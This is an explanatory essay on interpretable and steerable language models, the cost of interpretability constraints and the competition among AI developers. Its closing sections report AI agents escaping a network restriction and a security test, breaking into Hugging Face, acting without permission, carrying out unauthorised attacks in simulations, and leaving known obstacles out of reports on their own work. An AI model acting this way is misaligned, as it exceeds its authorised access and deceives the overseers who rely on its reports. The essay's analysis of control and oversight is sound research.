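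In the earlier example, "The defendant answered the", "judge" scored 5 and "waiter" 2. A third word, "seagull", starts at −2. Suppose the direction for "court proceedings" adds 2 to the score of "judge", adds nothing to "waiter" and takes 1.5 from "seagull". The table shows what happens when an engineer subtracts three times these effects. The percentages are the probabilities if these were the only three words.

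| Word | Effect of the direction | Original score | After plain subtraction | After subtracting only positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge | +2 | 5 (95%) | −1 (2%) | −1 (5%) |
| waiter | 0 | 2 (5%) | 2 (37%) | 2 (94%) |
| seagull | −1.5 | −2 (0.1%) | 2.5 (61%) | −2 (2%) |

Plain subtraction makes "seagull" the most probable word, although it has nothing to do with the sentence. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" this way, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. Their remedy is the last column, which sets negative effects to zero before subtracting:

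new score = old score − s × ReLU(effect of the direction)

where s is the strength of the suppression. Steerling also subtracts the direction from the hidden states of earlier layers, and the remedy doesn't cover that step.

This kind of suppression acts on words, which represent a concept imperfectly. The formula lowers the score of "judge" as much in a sentence about a singing contest as in one about a trial. A model could also keep reasoning about a trial in words that the direction doesn't affect.

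### Steering compared with prompting

Madsen and colleagues tested how well they could push Steerling towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated the result from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for the quality of the text. They combined the two average ratings in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

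harmonic mean = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

For comparison, they simply put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

| Version of Steerling-8B | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training | Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

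Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did but produced worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the main training, which included no injected concepts.

They therefore added short training phases on text in which each token is labeled with the concepts it expresses. They injected a concept at the labeled tokens and rewarded the model for activating it and for producing words typical of it. In short comparison runs, the harmonic mean was 1.19 with these phases and 1.09 without them. The final score of 1.15 nearly equals the score for prompting, but prompting was tested on the earlier version of the model, and the further training may have improved prompting too.

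Taking the harmonic mean of two averages also overstates the results. Suppose an unreadable text full of the concept scores 2 for concept and 0 for fluency, and a fluent text that leaves out the concept scores 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean, though neither text is useful. When Madsen and colleagues scored each text separately and then averaged the scores, the result for steering after further training was 0.96.

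In ordinary models, steering has on average done worse than prompting. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. The models had to follow an instruction and work the concept into the answer. A language model then rated how well the answer included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers also used AUC to measure how well each method detected a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models.

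| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier of hidden states) | 0.94 | 0.10 |

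In these results, methods that detected a concept well did not necessarily steer the model well. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering the model towards it. Using labelled examples to choose the sparse autoencoder's directions raised its detection score from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve its steering. An engineer can therefore detect a concept accurately and still have no good way to control it.

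Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to their labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) supports this. It replaces labels written by a language model with labels based on annotated data and finds that autoencoders steer much better than *AxBench* reported, though still not quite as well as prompting.

These scores don't show that Steerling is easier to steer than Gemma, because Steerling's test didn't also require the text to follow an instruction. That requirement matters because stronger steering made every steering method in *AxBench* worse at following instructions.

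Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.71 in the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score of ReFT-r1, the best steering method, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, steering will fall further behind prompting as models grow.

Steering could still be useful where prompting fails. A user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its written instructions, but no prompt can remove a direction the operator adds to the hidden state. These benchmarks don't include users who try to get around the control, so they don't measure how much this advantage matters. The operator also has to apply steering every time the model runs, and the faulty behaviour may return when the steering stops.

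### When the readable part leaves something out

An engineer can control only what is in the readable part of a model. If Steerling had a concept for deception and an engineer suppressed it, the same information could still reach the output through an unnamed concept or the unexplained residual. It could also pass through a concept with an unrelated name, which researchers call concept leakage. Training the model to predict text encourages leakage, because a concept's activation helps prediction more if it carries extra information. Madsen and colleagues limit leakage by mixing in correct labels, but they phase these out during the further training, since no labels exist when people use the model.

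They can reply that a user can treat an output with a large unexplained share as less trustworthy, though the size of that share doesn't show what it contains.

Another risk is that training a model to score well on a measure of interpretability may move computation where the measure doesn't detect it, because training lowers a penalty in whatever way is easiest. For example, if a developer penalises the number of active neurons, the model could end up with two concepts in one neuron, one at weak activations and the other at strong ones. If the developer then judges each neuron by the texts that activate it most, they will miss the concept at weak activations, and the model will look more readable than before.

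Steerling's training had a gap of this kind. Once the model relied entirely on its own concept predictions, the loss that keeps named and unnamed concepts apart did not constrain the residual, so the residual could duplicate what the named concepts represent. The developers noticed this and added a second term to prevent it. They knew their design well enough to find the gap, but someone who trains on a single readability score may not know where to look for one.

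Developers can guard against this by reserving some measures for testing rather than training. Madsen and colleagues at first did this with the match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, so the good scores on that measure are more convincing. The later steering phases weakened this test by rewarding the model for linking concepts to typical words. A hard limit is also safer than a penalty because a weight fixed at zero can't carry any signal, though the remaining weights can still take on more complicated roles.

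### What if the human concepts are wrong?

A model that must use human concepts inherits their errors. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. An interpretable model of combustion built then would have had a neuron for phlogiston. It would have been easy to read but would have wrongly predicted that metals lose weight when they burn.

Developers can reduce this problem by constraining the model less, which leaves it freer to form its own concepts, but a lightly constrained model is almost as hard to interpret as an ordinary one. Heavy constraints make a model readable but much less efficient, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the case of sparse weights. Steerling falls in between, with three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. People can study the unnamed concepts later and may learn something new from them, but until they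 do, that part of the model is no easier to inspect than an ordinary model.

By the same argument, interpretability could also raise capability. If a constraint makes a model less capable because it uses the wrong concepts, the right concepts should help. A combustion model that explicitly represents oxygen would be easier to understand than one that doesn't, and more accurate, because it wouldn't have to learn oxygen's role from the data. Garouani and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in an experiment on DNA, where correct rules improved a network's accuracy and wrong ones reduced it.

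For language, nobody has yet shown such a gain. It is also far from clear that anyone could write down the right concepts for all of language in advance. Understanding how a trained model works might reveal them, but knowledge that explains a model's behaviour may not make training more efficient. If the right concepts made models more capable, developers could use those concepts to build stronger systems before understanding the systems well enough to control them.

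### Open models and readable models

Publishing a model doesn't make it interpretable, and an owner can keep an interpretable model secret. All four combinations exist:

| | People can follow its workings | People can't follow its workings |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The three-rule CORELS list for predicting arrests | Llama 3 and other ordinary models with public weights |
| Secret | COMPAS, if Rudin is right that it would be readable once published | Most companies' flagship language models |

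Steerling-8B falls between the columns of the top row, since its weights are public and its last step is readable.

A lender, for example, has reasons to want a model that is interpretable but secret. Its staff need to check decisions, and it has to justify them to customers. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) points out that European and US law requires explanations for high-stakes decisions such as refusing a loan. But a competitor who knew the whole model could use it without paying for the data and work behind it.

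Explanations make an interpretable model easy to copy. A competitor can submit an invented loan application, read the reason for the refusal, and then move one value just past the limit. If the reason was an income below $5,000, the competitor next submits an application with an income of $5,001. After enough of these queries, the competitor can train a close copy. Zhong and colleagues worry that companies will avoid interpretable models for this reason and keep using black boxes with unreliable explanations.

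Their method works on models made of if-then rules and gives away as little as possible with each refusal:

1. Find a rule in the model that the applicant meets, such as "income below $5,000".
2. Add other conditions that are true of the applicant, up to a set number, choosing those that make the explanation fit as few people in the company's data as possible. The result might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under".
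3. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, use it again.

Suppose 200 people in the data have incomes below $5,000, and 30 of them are 20 or younger. The full rule reveals the decision for all 200, while the longer explanation reveals it for only those 30. Zhong and colleagues tested their method against three strategies for copying a model, using six ways of explaining it, and found that the method protected the model effectively.

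They call the longer explanation faithful because everyone who fits it would be refused. They also note that the company could split its rule in two by age without changing any decisions, and the longer explanation would then be one of its actual rules. But although the explanation is true, an applicant can't use it to work out what to change. The applicant will probably conclude that being 20 counted against them, when their age had no effect on the decision. They may then wait until they are older, which would make no difference.

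In this arrangement, the owner can inspect and correct the model, but outsiders have to take its explanations on trust. An applicant can't check that an explanation matches the secret rules, though a regulator with access to the whole model could. Publishing a readable model gives control to everyone, including people who might misuse it. Anyone who downloads Steerling can amplify or suppress its concepts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use better control over a model's outputs to manipulate information.

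## Is the cost worth paying when others build without these limits?

A developer that gives up capability for more control falls behind competitors that don't. If training compute keeps growing as it has, the delay ranges from about two weeks for models with removable modules to more than four years for models with the sparsest weights. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what the model is for and whether competitors face the same delay.

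### From extra compute to lost time

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a design that needs m times as much compute reaches a given capability later by

delay in years = ln m / ln g

The table applies this to multipliers from earlier sections. Its last column covers Epoch AI's interval.

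| Constraint | Compute multiplier | Delay at 5 times a year | Delay at 6 to 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 1.06 | 13 days | 12 to 15 days |
| Avoiding loops, low estimate | 2 | 5 months | 4.6 to 6 months |
| Avoiding loops, high estimate | 10 | 17 months | 15 to 20 months |
| Sparse weights, low estimate | 100 | 2.9 years | 2.6 to 3.3 years |
| Sparse weights, high estimate | 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.9 to 5 years |

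Steerling's named concepts have no row because nobody has measured their multiplier at the size of a usable model.

These delay estimates hold only if the developer can keep buying more compute. Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year. A developer that waited 2.9 years to make up for a factor of 100 would pay about 36 times today's price for a training run, for a model that only matched its competitors' current ones.

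Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, which fits the trend once chip improvements are included. But Epoch AI notes that the top companies may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, and their growth would then depend more on how fast chip production grows. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. At that rate, making up for a factor of 100 would take five years.

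Better algorithms could shorten the delay or lengthen it. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If they work equally well for the constrained design, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the delay for a factor of 100 falls to 1.7 years. If they work only for ordinary models, that factor triples every year and the constrained model falls further behind.

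The formula also leaves out the cost of running the model, which sparse weights raise by the same factor as the cost of training. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, if the factor is 100, a sparse model would take about 11.5 years to become as cheap to run as an equally capable ordinary model is today.

### Reasons to accept the cost

The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes making AI safe, which means building a powerful system and then trying to restrain it, from making safe AI. The latter means choosing a design that developers can show to be safe before anyone uses it, as engineers have to do for aircraft. On this view, developers shouldn't measure a controllable model against the most capable uncontrolled one, because nobody should be running the uncontrolled one. Companies do run such models, though, and their customers would notice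 if a controllable replacement were less capable.

Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, proposed a "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. It would form theories about the world and estimate how probable statements are, but have no goals of its own. It could help with research, or check an agent's planned actions and block those that seem too likely to cause harm. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related case for "tool AI". He sees the greatest danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and thinks systems lacking at least one of these properties could provide most of the benefits people want.

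Both proposals mainly give up autonomous action, which may be a small loss for a chemist and a large one for a company that wants software to do an employee's job. Users can also easily get around the restriction by writing a short program that repeatedly asks the system what to do next and carries out the answer, which turns the system into an agent.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), suggests that the law could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. A requirement limited to those cases would not reduce accuracy. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

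Regulators would still have to decide how to measure performance, and Bell and colleagues' housing data showed how much the gap can depend on that choice. A company that sells black boxes also has little reason to search for an interpretable model that would make its product illegal. In 2018, Rudin suggested a weaker rule that would require companies introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Kayser-Bril's rule would change nothing for large language models at present, because no interpretable one is known to perform as well as the best ordinary ones.

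### Reasons to refuse it

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but more general methods that use more computation eventually overtake these systems, as happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. Steerling's library of named concepts could be another example.

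Sutton's argument is about which methods become most capable, and people may have good reasons to choose a less capable one. It also applies less to constraints such as training with sparse weights, which don't tell a model what to learn.

Competition makes it hard for one company to accept even a modest loss of capability. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, only 6 to 7 months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. If compute grows fivefold a year, a leading company whose limits made it use about 2.4 times as much compute to reach the same capabilities would lose that lead. A much smaller increase would put it behind its closest rivals.

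Companies accept some delay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development in September 2026, even at a cost. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

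A six-week delay corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.2, and a four-month delay to about 1.7. So one leading company has, by its own account, accepted delays longer than removable modules would cause, and nearly as long as a multiplier of two would cause. Nothing suggests that any company would accept a multiplier of 100.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether even the six weeks mean much, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company kept releasing products in the meantime. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

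Competition sometimes promotes safety. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. This could spread measures that sacrifice little capability, but a company is unlikely to accept falling three years behind to attract job candidates.

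A less capable model also does less good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered the field because he expected AI to speed up the search for medical treatments. If he is right, patients would be among those harmed by a long delay. Restrictions can also hamper people who work on safety. OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky hacking requests in GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company admits this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

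### How the answer depends on use

A bank that chooses an interpretable credit model isn't competing to build the most powerful AI system. It gives up little overall accuracy, so the main drawback is the work of building and checking the model. That work seems worthwhile for decisions people may want to contest, unless the model does much worse on the cases that matter most.

Small language models in hospitals are a harder case. TechTarget's *How a clinical-reasoning framework can help improve smaller AI models' performance* describes a study of whether they can help emergency departments decide when to discharge patients. The researchers turned each model's written reasoning into graphs and compared the small models' reasoning with that of large models, physicians and clinical guidelines. The small models failed to ask relevant questions and considered irrelevant details. Supplying the missing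 questions, such as whether an older patient lives alone or has had a fall, could raise a small model's performance to about 86% of a large model's.

The remaining gap could mean that some patients go home too early. But many rural hospitals can't afford a large model, so their alternative may be no model at all. A physician would still make the final decision and could inspect the model's reasoning. The study didn't deploy the model, so it doesn't show whether busy staff would catch its mistakes. The method also used large models to find what the small ones had missed.

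Many users of a general assistant would barely notice a small loss of capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the more efficient Sol for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much per token and nearly matches Astra on one coding benchmark (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

However, choosing the lighter model doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine to run code of their choice. Infobae reports that Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship.

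### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Agents that carry out long tasks on their own are the hardest case, because companies compete intensely to build them and losing control of them can do the most damage. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

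In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Here the trade-off was between persistence and restraint. The model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but a model that pushes through obstacles may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle to push through.

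A lack of control can therefore also delay a developer. OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in October but released it on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks late depending on the intended date. That delay corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.08 to 1.23. A constraint with a smaller multiplier would have saved OpenAI time if it had prevented the problem.

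OpenAI also lost time to a separate incident. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by 17 November training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

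Nobody has shown that a smaller or more interpretable model would have avoided these problems. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults by testing its behaviour, and such tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

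The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have recognised that they were simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Anyone reading that reasoning could have predicted the violation, but would have needed a way to stop it. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

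Developers also suffer only part of the harm when they lose control of a model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A company that considers only the harm to itself will accept less delay than would be best for everyone.

### Would common rules change the calculation?

If one company accepts a compute multiplier of two, it falls five months behind its competitors. If a common rule makes them all accept it, none of them falls behind the others, but the public waits five months longer for the benefits of each new capability.

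OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule of this kind in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and would not exceed them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). A developer with an interpretable design could catch up while competitors waited at the limit. All developers would also have a reason to invest in interpretability, because their further progress would depend on it.

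Small differences in perplexity would matter a lot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's later models. A constraint that raised a loss of 0.80 by 5% would undo about a fifth of that progress.

The proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies measure perplexity on different text, and nobody knows how low it can go. Reasoning before answering also makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within a limit on perplexity alone and still build a far more powerful system.

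Existing commitments are weaker. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps may reveal more failures of control, but they don't require companies to build smaller or more interpretable models.

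Amodei wants legislation because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind every company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his proposals, which include mandatory testing, independent assessors inside companies and a regulator that could block dangerous releases. Such a law could also reward interpretable designs if regulators accepted evidence from inside a model as part of a safety case.

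A national law doesn't bind foreign competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making advanced AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Their disagreement matters less for a constraint that delays development by a few weeks, because one country could impose it on its own companies without losing much of its lead. A constraint like sparse weights would set those companies back about three years or more, which they could accept only if foreign developers did too.
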